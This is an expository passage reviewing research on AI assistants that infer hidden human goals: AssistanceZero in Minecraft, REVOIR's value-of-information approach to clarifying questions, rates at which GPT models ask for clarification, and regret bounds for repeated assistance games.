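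In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The reward is 1 for a correct change to a block and -1 for a wrong one. An assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses were wrong. The AssistanceZero method separately learns to predict the plan and the player's next action, then searches ahead using both predictions.

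AssistanceZero reduced a simulated player's actions from 245 to 179 per house, while an assistant that imitated an expert helper reduced them only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke a wrongly placed block, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with a system trained by full RLHF.

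*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program for language models that compares asking the user a question with acting immediately. It lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates how the user would answer a question. It asks only if the expected reward after the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the value of acting now.

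They tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The table shows the results for users whose preferences were not among the examples the system had seen:

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% |
| A model fine-tuned to ask questions | about 44% |

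With examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model and did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. The examples alone added 6.5 points, which suggests how much a good prior helps. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a wrong answer, and relied on their corrections instead. The users in both tests were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave trials with real people to future work.

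Language models do not reliably ask for clarification on their own. In the same question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a model places pieces by following sometimes ambiguous instructions. With text input, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, GPT-5.5, the newest of the three models, in 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. All three asked more often when they were less certain which piece the person meant.

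### A regret bound for assistance

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove the first regret bounds for efficient learning in repeated assistance games. In each round, the person observes their current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The comparator is the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. For a factor α between 0 and 1,

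assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward received).

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. It grows as √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. If the best pair would earn a reward of 1 in each of a million rounds, the theorem guarantees a total of only about 632,000, minus the regret. No efficient algorithm can achieve such a guarantee with a larger α unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP.

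The theorem allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so it doesn't cover an assistant that influences the person's preferences. It also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm. The assistant never observes the person's preference, but it receives the reward as a number after every round, and that information is missing when nobody can write the objective down.
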